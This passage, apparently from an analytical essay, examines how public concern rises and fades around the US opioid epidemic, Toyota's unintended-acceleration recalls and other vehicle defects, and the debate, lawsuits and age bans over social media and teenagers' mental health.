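Cable coverage fell from its 2017 peak before the last of the three laws passed. Public concern soon weakened too. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who called drug addiction a major problem in their community fell from 42 percent in early 2018 to 35 percent in the autumn of 2021. Overdose deaths from all drugs did not fall with concern and reached nearly 110,000 in 2022, as CBS News' *Overdose deaths fall for 3rd straight year* reports. The COVID-19 pandemic surely drew attention away, but the decline shows even a record death toll may not keep concern high.

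Opioid deaths then fell quickly, from 79,358 in 2023 to 54,045 in 2024, according to *Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 44,564 for 2025. Researchers have suggested several causes, including wider use of the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, better access to treatment and a weaker supply of fentanyl. KFF says no single cause can be identified, so it would be premature to credit the decline to public concern.

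The death rate in 2025 was about the same as in 2016, when it was rising and television began to treat opioids as a crisis. In 2025 that rate was good news because it had fallen from its peak. People seem to have compared it with the previous year's rate, as they do when other baselines shift.

Settlement money depends less on public attention. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and three large distributors completed a settlement worth up to $26 billion, with some payments spread over 18 years. At least 85 percent must go towards dealing with the epidemic, so states and towns will have money to spend on it well into the 2030s, even if television coverage fades. CBS News lists settlement money as one possible reason for the fall in deaths.

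Federal policy has been less steady. Congress let the authorisation for many of the SUPPORT Act's programmes lapse in 2023 and renewed it in December 2025. But HealthDay's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Fell to Pre-Pandemic Levels in 2025* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is cutting programmes that supply clean syringes or run hotlines for people using drugs alone. KFF also reports cuts to federal staff and grants, and a turn towards enforcement that includes calling illicit fentanyl a "Weapon of Mass Destruction". Brandon Marshall, who studies overdoses at Brown University, warned that deaths could rise as fast as they had fallen if governments relaxed their efforts.

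Earlier in the epidemic, white Americans had a higher opioid death rate than Black Americans, but by 2024 the rate was 22.8 per 100,000 among Black Americans and 17.5 among white Americans. If sympathy depended on seeing the victims as white, it should now weaken. The turn towards enforcement is consistent with that, but it also followed a change of government, and white people still account for most of the deaths.

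National figures can make the problem look closer to solved than it is. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports nearly 68,000 overdose deaths from all drugs in the year to March 2026, about 9,500 fewer than in the previous year. Deaths fell in 842 counties but rose in 430. In Rio Arriba County, New Mexico, the rate was 173 per 100,000 residents, more than seven times the national rate in 2024. For nearly half of all counties, it is unclear from public figures whether deaths are rising or falling, because the CDC withholds any count between one and nine.

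## Does a cluster need a trigger? Vehicle defects

A driver who reports that a car sped up by itself can only describe what happened, whereas a coroner who reports an overdose usually gives a cause of death. The driver may also tell a dealer, an insurer or a lawyer instead of NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. In the 2000s NHTSA received 30,000 to 50,000 complaints a year about all kinds of faults, so a cluster of complaints about one defect could easily go unnoticed. In the best-known US case, Toyota's, most people noticed the problem only after one crash.

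### Toyota before the crash

In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which controls the engine's power. In the late 1990s Toyota began replacing the cable with sensors and a computer, and it introduced this electronic throttle in the Camry and the Lexus ES for the 2002 model year. Reports of cars speeding up on their own then increased. NHTSA's *Toyota Sudden Acceleration Background & Timeline Of NHTSA Actions* shows that Toyotas accounted for about 4 percent of complaints about unintended acceleration in 2000, 7 percent in 2003 and 20 percent in 2004. The insurer State Farm told NHTSA in 2004 that claims had surged with the 2002 Camry, according to *Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles*, a report for Congress by Kirchhoff and Peterman (2010). But Toyota was also selling more cars, and news of a federal investigation prompted many of the 2004 complaints.

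NHTSA examined the problem eight times between 2003 and 2009. It denied five petitions from owners and closed another case without finding a defect. The other two led to small recalls of 55,000 floor mats in 2007 and about 26,500 Sienna minivans in 2009.

The agency's caution went back to the Audi 5000. In the 1980s, NHTSA received 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with 28 per 100,000 for the average car, according to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*. After a television programme showed an Audi apparently out of control, the company's American sales fell from 74,000 in 1985 to 12,000 in 1991. Two government studies concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. The researchers could not explain how a car's brakes could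 fail at the same moment as its throttle, then recover without signs of damage.

NHTSA applied the same reasoning to Toyota. In November 2009, the Los Angeles Times' *Runaway Toyota cases ignored* reported that investigators had set aside complaints from drivers who said their brakes had not stopped the car. The agency counted 20 cases as relevant in its 2004 investigation, but the newspaper found more than 400 reports about the same models. In 2005 Jordan Ziprin, an owner in Phoenix, petitioned the agency with nearly 1,200 complaints, and it discounted all but his own. NHTSA defended the exclusions, saying it still reviewed every complaint for other problems.

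Five complaints about the new Lexus ES 350 achieved more than Ziprin's 1,200. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2007 because they described an unusual problem. Drivers had deliberately pressed the accelerator, and the car had stayed at full power after they lifted their foot, in some cases for several miles. These reports left fewer possible explanations than reports of a car leaping forward in a car park, which could result from a defect or a confused driver. A thousand reports of that kind prove little about either. Investigators found that a loose rubber floor mat could trap the Lexus's pedal. That July, a Camry with a trapped pedal hit another car in San Jose, California, and killed the other driver. NHTSA identified the cause and pressed Toyota for a recall, but Toyota replaced only the mats.

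### A recorded emergency call

On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving three members of his family near San Diego in a Lexus ES 350 on loan from a dealer. The car accelerated to more than 100 miles an hour, clipped another vehicle and left the road, killing all four. A passenger had called 911, and the recording captured their last seconds. Investigators found a mat from a different Lexus model melted onto the accelerator pedal. Three days earlier, another customer had the same problem in the same car, freed the pedal and told the dealership.

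The Saylor crash is a clear example of a trigger because its cause was the one NHTSA had already found in San Jose. The recording and Saylor's presumed skill as a driver set it apart. In his *Statement of Clarence M. Ditlow On Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2010), the director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told senators that the recalls would not have happened without the recording. According to NHTSA's more technical explanation in *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), the crash showed officials that replacing mats was not enough, because other mats could trap the pedal too.

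On 5 October 2009, Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles to reshape or replace their pedals. In January 2010 it added 1.1 million vehicles to that recall, recalled 2.3 million for a separate fault that made pedals stick, and temporarily stopped selling eight models. Many vehicles were in both recalls. Congressional committees held seven hearings over the next four months. In April Toyota agreed to pay $16.375 million, the maximum fine, because NHTSA had found that it waited at least four months to report the sticking pedals.

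### Complaints about earlier crashes

In the nearly ten years before the October recall, NHTSA received 11 complaints alleging that unintended acceleration in Toyotas had killed a total of 15 people. By 5 March 2010 it had received 39 more, alleging 45 deaths. Half of the new complaints concerned crashes more than two years old, some from as far back as 2001.

IndustryWeek's *89 Deaths Linked to Toyota Complaints* (2010) reported that the number of alleged deaths had risen from 34 in February to 89 in May. CBS News' headline, *Toyota "Unintended Acceleration" Has Killed 89*, stated the allegation as fact, although the article said only that acceleration may have been involved. Claims Journal (2010) noted that nobody had verified the complaints and that complaints typically increase after a recall.

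NHTSA assumes that each complaint represents a larger number of unreported incidents. If the proportion of drivers who complain stays the same, more complaints mean more incidents, but publicity can raise that proportion. Suppose 1,000 cars a year accelerate unexpectedly and 5 percent of their drivers complain. The agency receives 50 complaints a year, and after ten years 9,500 incidents remain unreported. If, after a famous crash, 20 percent of that year's drivers complain, along with 10 percent of the earlier drivers who had not, the agency will receive 200 complaints about new incidents and 950 about old ones. That is 23 times the usual number, although incidents have not increased.

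The real figures fit this explanation. Normally, 64 percent of all complaints reached NHTSA within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42 percent of complaints about unintended acceleration did, and 26 percent described incidents more than a year old. Complaints about other manufacturers and unrelated faults also rose.

Manufacturers can also use publicity to explain away complaints. In 2008 the owner of a Toyota Tacoma pickup petitioned NHTSA after finding 32 times as many complaints of sudden acceleration about his model as about any other pickup. Toyota attributed the complaints to media and internet exposure, but the owner told the Los Angeles Times that he could find no sign of heavy coverage.

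A late report may still be true, since a family that had blamed itself for a crash may have had good reason to reconsider. But far more deaths were alleged than established. By the end of 2010, NHTSA's files contained 75 fatal incidents with 93 deaths, and only 21 of the incidents included a specific claim that the vehicle had accelerated unintentionally. NHTSA had traced only two fatal crashes to a problem with the vehicle, Saylor's and one in San Jose, which together killed five people. Most of the deaths that made Toyota's neglect look so shocking in 2010 were reported to the agency after the trigger.

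### What investigators found

In March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to investigate whether the electronic throttle could be responsible. NASA's engineers analysed the Camry's software, tested cars whose owners had complained, and exposed vehicles to stronger electromagnetic interference than European rules require. They identified two ways the throttle could theoretically open wide without a driver's foot on the pedal. One was a software failure that the backup processor did not detect. The other was a pair of faults in the pedal sensors that imitated a normal signal from the driver.

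Those two sensor faults would have to produce particular electrical resistances in the right order. The engineers expected that for every such pair, many single faults would set off a warning and lead to a repair. Toyota's warranty records contained fewer of these repairs than there were complaints of powerful acceleration, so this explanation was implausible. The engineers found no software fault that would cause the acceleration, but acknowledged that no practical amount of testing could rule one out.

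NHTSA inspected 58 crashes with reported or suspected unintended acceleration. It chose vehicles likely to have data from an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of information around a crash. Investigators dropped six crashes without usable data and 12 in which the driver seemed inattentive or asleep. They attributed one of the remaining 40 to a trapped pedal and the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of those 39 cases, the driver never touched the brake. Twenty-four of the drivers were 65 or older.

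These crashes were recent, and Toyota had already begun its recalls, so the sample cannot show how often mats had caused trouble before. NHTSA's tests also gave some support to drivers whose complaints it had once set aside, because they showed that someone with a trapped pedal could truthfully report that the brakes had stopped working. The brakes could overcome full throttle from a low speed, but at high speed, pumping them with the throttle open depleted the vacuum that assists them, and prolonged braking made them overheat.

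The National Academies said NHTSA was right to close its investigation of the electronics, but warned that blaming a driver should not end the search for causes in the car. For example, pedal design might make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA's testers had noticed that the accelerator and brake in the 2002 Camry felt somewhat alike.

### The dispute in court

*Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consulting firm critical of the official investigations, argued that neither NHTSA nor Toyota had found all the causes. Two of the crashes on Ditlow's list reached juries in October 2013. In Los Angeles, jurors cleared Toyota over the death of Noriko Uno, who had crashed on the same day as the Saylors. In Oklahoma, jurors found Toyota responsible for the crash of a 2005 Camry that injured its driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her friend Barbara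 Schwarz. A software expert had testified that a memory error could disable the program controlling the throttle. The jurors awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before they could decide on punitive damages.

The Oklahoma jury found an electronic cause more likely than not in one crash, but its verdict does not establish the cause of other crashes. The criminal case had a firmer basis in the mechanical faults. In March 2014, when much of the public argument was about electronics, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion and admitted misleading the public about trapped and sticking pedals.

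### Firestone, General Motors and Takata

Three other defects became scandals after years of warnings. In the table, the warning period runs from an early documented warning to the first large recall. The death counts are not directly comparable because some are allegations, some are claims that a compensation fund accepted, and some are deaths that investigators confirmed.

| Case | Years of warning | American deaths | What exposed the pattern | Main law or penalty |
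|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers | At least 2, from 1998 | 271 alleged | Television report | TREAD Act of 2000 |
| Toyota acceleration | 6, from 2003 | 93 alleged; 5 traced to the vehicle | Crash with a recorded call | $1.2 billion criminal settlement |
| General Motors ignition switches | About 9, from 2005 | 124 accepted for compensation | Lawsuit over one death | $900 million criminal settlement |
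| Takata airbags | About 10, from 2004 | At least 28 confirmed | Further deaths and newspaper investigations | Guilty plea and $1 billion in penalties |

Concern about Firestone tyres grew without a single triggering crash like Saylor's in the Toyota case, because journalists connected the crashes themselves. Treads were peeling off the tyres, and some of the Ford Explorers fitted with them rolled over. A State Farm researcher noticed the pattern in insurance claims and alerted NHTSA in 1998, but the agency did not investigate. In February 2000 the Houston television station KHOU reported on a series of these crashes, and viewers responded with stories of their own. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres in August, and Congress passed the TREAD Act in October. Ditlow thought a larger programme of crash investigations could have revealed the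 problem by the mid-1990s.

In some General Motors cars, a heavy key ring or a jolt could turn off the ignition, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers knew about the stalling by 2005 but treated it as an inconvenience. NHTSA officials considered investigating in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. Brooke Melton's death in a Chevrolet Cobalt in Georgia in 2010 didn't draw national attention, but it led her parents to sue. Their engineer compared switches and discovered that the company had changed the part without changing its number. General Motors began its recall in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars for this defect.

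Takata's airbag inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. One ruptured in Alabama in 2004, but Honda's first American recall, in 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars. The recalls grew over several years. More deaths and a newspaper investigation made the defect a national scandal in 2014, and the American recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators.

Toyota is therefore the only one of the four with an obvious trigger. The Firestone and General Motors cases show that a reporter or an engineer can expose a cluster without a famous crash.

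### Why the early-warning data did not prevent delay

Congress passed the TREAD Act so that NHTSA would spot defects like those in Firestone tires sooner. The Act requires manufacturers to send the agency regular figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty repairs, and to disclose foreign recalls. Ditlow says the Act raised the maximum fine from $800,000 to $15 million.

The data did help in one Toyota case, when NHTSA's analysts noticed an unexplained trend in reports about the 2004 Sienna and investigators found a trim panel that could catch the accelerator. But the National Academies pointed out that warranty data would not be expected to reveal trapped pedals or drivers' mistakes. A pedal trapped under a mat is not broken, so a dealer has no warranty repair to record.

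NHTSA also struggled to analyse what it received. Ditlow quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that the computer system could not link deaths to a suspected defect or automatically alert staff when complaints and warranty claims rose together. Eight analysts had to review the data. Most of it was not public, so outsiders could not easily look for patterns the agency had missed. The ordinary complaints were hard to use too. The car-information company Edmunds reviewed those about newer cars and found that 30 percent were in the wrong category and more than 26 percent were duplicates.

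General Motors engineers had classified stalling as a convenience issue instead of a safety issue, a problem that better software would not have solved. Honda, a major customer of Takata, left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its reports between 2003 and 2014, and paid $70 million in fines. Any reporting system that relies on companies to classify their own failures, including one for AI incidents, can miss the cases it is meant to catch.

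### What Toyota changed in law

In 2010 committees in both houses of Congress approved bills that would have required event data recorders and brake override, which cuts engine power when a driver presses both pedals. The bills would also have greatly increased fines. Neither bill became law. The 2012 transport law raised the maximum fine to $35 million and ordered a study of vehicle electronics, but did not require recorders or brake override.

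NHTSA planned to propose both requirements itself by the end of 2011, according to Work Truck. It proposed them in 2012, then withdrew the recorder proposal in 2019, when nearly all new cars already had recorders. Toyota had meanwhile promised to make brake override standard on its new models. In 2015, after the General Motors and Takata scandals, Congress raised the maximum fine to $105 million. It had also raised the maximum after Firestone and Toyota, but had needed a new scandal each time.

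Both the trigger and the earlier record contributed to Toyota's large recall. The record alone had led to the replacement of 55,000 mats. Without that record, the Saylor crash might have looked like one dealer's mistake, but because NHTSA had understood the mat problem since 2007, it could demand a recall within a month. The case supports the weak claim for accumulation, that earlier incidents make a later trigger more effective, but counts against the strong claim, since thousands of complaints had failed to produce a comparable recall.

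Public concern about Toyota seems to have faded much sooner than the legal consequences. Toyota sold 35 percent more vehicles in the United States in March 2010 than a year earlier, although discounts helped and sales in March 2009 had been depressed by a recession. By 2012 it was again the world's largest carmaker. Sales measure only whether people trusted the brand enough to buy, and buyers may also have wanted stricter regulation. The response to Takata's recalls shows more directly how people behaved. Years after the scandal, millions of Americans were still driving with recalled airbags that a dealer would have replaced for free, though parts shortages had also delayed many repairs.

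## Can concern spread before the cause is settled? Social media and teenagers' mental health

Doctors cannot examine a depressed teenager and establish whether Instagram was responsible, as investigators could examine a Lexus and find the floor mat that had trapped its pedal. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has contributed to young people's distress. Parents, juries and legislators in many countries have acted anyway, though no single disaster prompted them.

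### From survey figures to a suspected cause

In 2011, 28 percent of American high-school students said in a federal survey that they had felt sad or hopeless for at least two weeks in a row during the past year. By 2021 the share had risen to 42 percent, and among girls it had risen from 36 to 57 percent. The suicide rate among young Americans had also been rising since about 2007. These indicators showed that there was a problem but did not identify its cause.

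The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?*, a 2017 article in *The Atlantic*, that teenagers' moods and habits had changed abruptly around 2012, when the share of Americans who owned a smartphone passed 50 percent. Teenagers were sleeping less and seeing less of their friends, and those who spent the most time on screens tended to be the least happy.

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, but that figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that on 11 of 12 kinds of difficulty, more of the struggling girls thought Instagram helped than hurt. Both sides relied on teenagers' opinions about what caused their own feelings, which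 are weak evidence. The slides did Facebook more damage as a sign that it had studied the problem and kept the results to itself.

In 2022, a London coroner held an inquest into the death of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at 14. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 2,100 Instagram posts related to depression, self-harm or suicide, and the coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death. In May 2023, the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, put the burden of proof on the companies rather than their critics when he wrote in an advisory that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children.

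In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, called for phone-free schools, no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16 and more unsupervised play. By the end of 2025, more than half of American states had restricted phones in schools. South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, promised a state law after his wife, who had been reading Haidt's book, urged him to act. The national government quickly followed with support from both main parties, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts.

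### Why the same data support opposite headlines

Most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask teenagers how much they use screens and how they feel. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, so Orben and Przybylski ran as many as they could and looked at the whole range of results. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, and eating potatoes had a negative association of nearly the same size.

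Twenge and Haidt objected that this average mixed girls with boys, and social media with television and games. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain about 2 to 4 percent of the variation. In surveys, girls who spend many hours a day on social media are also two or three times as likely to be depressed as light users.

The same data can show that heavy social media users have twice the risk of depression and that heavy use explains little of the variation in depression. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 girls are heavy users and 20 percent of them are depressed, compared with 10 percent of the other 800. Heavy users then have twice the risk, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only 0.12, and heavy use explains 1.5 percent of the variation. A writer can use these figures to alarm people by quoting the doubled risk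 or to calm them by quoting the 1.5 percent.

Neither figure shows what caused what. Depression may lead girls to spend more time online, or loneliness may lead to both. Following the same children for several years helps establish which came first. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), by Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues, followed 17,409 young people in Britain. Heavier use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, and again for both at 19, but lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), by Nagata and colleagues, followed nearly 12,000 children in the United States. When children's use rose above their own usual level, they had slightly more depressive symptoms the next year, but more symptoms did not predict more use.

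### What happens when people use it less

Experiments can test cause because researchers decide at random who gives up social media. In the largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025), researchers paid some of about 35,000 American adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Either change would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In an earlier four-week experiment with Facebook users, the improvement was 0.09 standard deviations.

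Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who doubts that social media does much harm, combined 27 experiments in a 2024 review and found an average effect of about 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that the review mixed breaks from social media that were long enough to help with breaks of a day or so, which may produce only withdrawal.

These experiments mostly recruited adults or university students. In a Danish trial that did include children, families were asked to cut leisure screen use to three hours a week for two weeks, and parents then reported a moderate improvement in their children's behaviour, about half a standard deviation. But only 89 families took part, the limit covered every kind of screen, and the parents knew which group they were in. Orben and other researchers have planned a trial with around 4,000 pupils in Bradford,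 England, from which we should learn much more.

Haidt also objects that even a large trial in which individuals quit social media separately cannot show what would happen if a whole group of friends quit together. A girl who gives up Instagram alone loses touch with friends who still use it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this objection. On average, American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave.

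*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) comes closer to measuring the group effect. Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, so the study could compare colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is good evidence of harm, but Facebook was then a website for students and didn't have today's video feeds.

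### Haidt and his critics

Haidt's wider argument rests on timing. Teenagers' mental health worsened in several English-speaking and Nordic countries in the early 2010s, just as they moved their social lives onto smartphones, and he thinks no other explanation fits so many countries at once. He suggests the harm might occur through lost sleep, less time with friends, fragmented attention and addiction. He also argues that governments should not wait for certainty, because restrictions cost little.

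Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, answered Haidt in *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and found small effects or none. In her view, young people who are already struggling use social media more, or differently, and a simple story about phones could draw attention away from violence, poverty and the shortage of treatment. Przybylski has said that Haidt lacks the extraordinary evidence his extraordinary claim needs. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared the spread of Facebook with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread psychological harm, although national averages could easily hide harm to 12-year-old girls. Orben's position is more complicated than her potato comparison suggests, because she has also found ages at which children may be more sensitive to social media.

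The US National Academies concluded in a 2023 review that the research did not support the claim that social media had changed adolescents' health across the whole population. School phone bans have produced little evidence for or against this claim. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools and found that students' mental well-being was no better in schools with strict phone rules, but they did not assign the rules at random.

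If distress follows a bell curve, the rise in sadness from 28 to 42 percent of students is a shift of roughly 0.38 standard deviations. The effects found in the large experiments, 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations, would account for between a tenth and a quarter of that. Haidt's explanation could account for most of the rise only if the effects on teenagers, on whole groups or over many years were several times larger than the effects on adults who stop using social media for a few weeks. They may be, but nobody has shown it. The most reasonable reading at present seems to be that social media does slight harm on average and more serious harm to some children.

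### When opinion moved

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American teenagers how social media affects people their age. The share who said the effect was mostly negative rose from 24 percent in 2018 to 32 percent in spring 2022 and 48 percent in autumn 2024. That is about two points a year over the first period, which included Haugen's leak, and more than six points a year over the second, which included Murthy's advisory and Haidt's book. Three surveys are too few to date a jump to a particular month, but they suggest that the leak, though prominent in Washington, did not change teenagers' minds by itself.

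In 2024, only 14 percent of teenagers said social media had a mostly negative effect on them personally, up from 9 percent in 2022. People often believe that media influence others more than themselves, so some of the concern may be about imagined harm to others. Concern also grew while depression, the main problem, was easing among teenagers. In a federal survey, the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8 percent in 2021 to 15.4 percent in 2024.

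Opinion among Australian adults changed faster. YouGov found 61 percent in favour of banning under-16s from social media in August 2024 and 77 percent that November, after the government had adopted the idea. No new finding about harm preceded the rise. Voters may have been following politicians who agreed with one another. Support among parents has since held steady. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reports parental support of 68.6 percent just before or as the law took effect and 68.1 percent three months later.

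### The American trials of 2026

Bereaved families and others had by then filed thousands of lawsuits in the United States. The first to reach a jury concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian who had started on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for users' posts, so her lawyers challenged the apps' design instead. On 25 March 2026, the jury found Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, negligent and awarded her $6 million, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

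Jurors had seen internal Meta documents. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one on the need to bring in future teenage users "as tweens", although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Both companies said they would appeal, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from sexual predators. That case involved a different harm, and its cause is much less disputed.

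In August, Meta ended a federal trial by settling with 29 states for $17.1 billion, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. Deals with most of the other states and territories brought the total to as much as $18 billion, but *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) notes that $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar agreements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' time, block their access at night and stop notifications during school hours. A larger penalty, $25 billion in New Mexico in October, concerned data privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

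As of early November, Kaley's was still the only individual case with a verdict. The next plaintiff dropped the remaining claims against Meta, and two more teenagers settled with every company before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents private. Settlements may therefore deny campaigners the public scenes that trials provide.

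The lawsuits have done little to answer the scientific question of how much of the national rise in depression social media caused. Jurors decided only whether two companies' negligence had harmed one woman, and a company may settle because a trial is expensive and embarrassing.

### The first results from Australia

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million Australian accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. The effect on children was much smaller than one might expect from that number. The eSafety Commissioner surveyed more than 4,000 families around the time the ban began and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Half of those who still had an account said the platform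 had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that many children can watch videos without an account, and that the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. A study in the *BMJ* followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. The researchers found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*.

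Most children in the official survey reported little or no change in their well-being. This is poor evidence that social media is harmless, because four in five were still using it. The survey also had no comparison group in another country, and it compared the end of one Australian school year with the start of the next.

The survey found more change in what families thought was normal. The share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 percent, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent. This is roughly what Haidt's argument about groups predicts. But the share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent, perhaps because some children had begun to hide their use.

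The government has blamed the platforms for the disappointing figures and doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million. In October the communications minister said she expected the regulator to take five platforms to court, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*.

### Which countries followed

More than 60 countries are formally exploring restrictions, but only seven had put bans into effect by mid-October 2026 (Perrino, *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, 2026). The table gives some of the main examples, drawn from Perrino, Daily Sabah's *EU states join growing list mulling social media ban for children* (2026), Legal 500's *Türkiye’s New Age Verification Regime For Social Media Is Now In Force* (2026), Biometric Update's *Andorra sets 16 years as minimum age* and, for France, Centrum.cz's *Polsko chce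 zakázat sociální sítě dětem do 15 let* (2026).

| Country | Minimum age | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| Indonesia | 16 | In force since March 2026 |
| Türkiye | 15 | In force since 1 November 2026 |
| Andorra | 16, on selected networks | Passed on 26 November 2026 |
| Malaysia | 16 | Postponed from June 2026 to January 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | 15 | Announced in August 2026, to start about a year later |
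| France | 15 | Constitutional Council rejected a ban without a parental exception in August 2026 |

Support for acting on young people's social media use has evidently spread further than support for any particular measure. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed rules that would keep children under 13 off social media and allow 13- and 14-year-olds only limited, parent-supervised accounts. Cyprus Mail's *Social media age limits* (2026) adds that the proposal targets features such as infinite scrolling. Perrino sees a general preference for safer design over complete bans, and Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have opposed or ruled out a full ban.

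### What kept concern going

Concern about teenagers' phones hardly needs incidents to sustain it, because worried parents see the phones every day and an ordinary argument about bedtime can renew the worry. Most people have no such reminder of overdoses or car crashes once the news fades, until the next one happens. Seeing the phone and the bad mood together also makes people confident that the phone is the cause.

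Bereaved parents made the worry more serious. Ian Russell has campaigned in Britain since 2019. According to CBS News, Wayne Holdsworth has spoken at more than 100 Australian schools since his son Mac took his own life after a criminal blackmailed him with an intimate photo. Parents also travelled from across the United States to attend Kaley's trial. These parents' children died in varied circumstances, and blackmail by an adult is a very different danger from hours of scrolling. Campaigners have gained from treating these dangers as a single social media problem, but a minimum age may not address each of them equally well.

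Internal documents gave people somebody to blame, much as they did with opioids, so politicians could act without criticising parents or teenagers. In the United States, the issue also avoided the partisan division that blocks gun laws. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, though the House did not pass it before that Congress ended. Republican and Democratic attorneys general also sued Meta together. A minimum age is easier to explain than rules on the design of a recommendation algorithm.

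The case is therefore stronger evidence than the opioid epidemic that concern can grow without a decisive event. No single revelation seems to have been essential, and many people already shared the concern before the first verdict. It is weaker evidence that accumulated *harm* builds concern, because people may have been responding to accumulating books, leaks and campaigns. Those who think organisers matter most can also cite this case.

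### Does lasting concern show that the harm is real?

Parents' worries are some evidence, because parents know their own children well and may notice a change before researchers have measured it. But when many parents notice that unhappy teenagers use their phones a lot, they are mostly observing the same correlation, which doesn't show that phones cause the unhappiness. Many have also read the same book, so their views are not independent. Teenagers who keep hearing that social media is bad for them may start to blame it for unhappiness that has other causes.

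Adults have worried wrongly about new media before. Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes a 1941 study whose author believed that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben argues that with each new medium, politicians ask scientists for answers, the scientists start again from nothing, and another technology arrives before they finish. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham persuaded many Americans that comic books caused delinquency. Carol Tilley later found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

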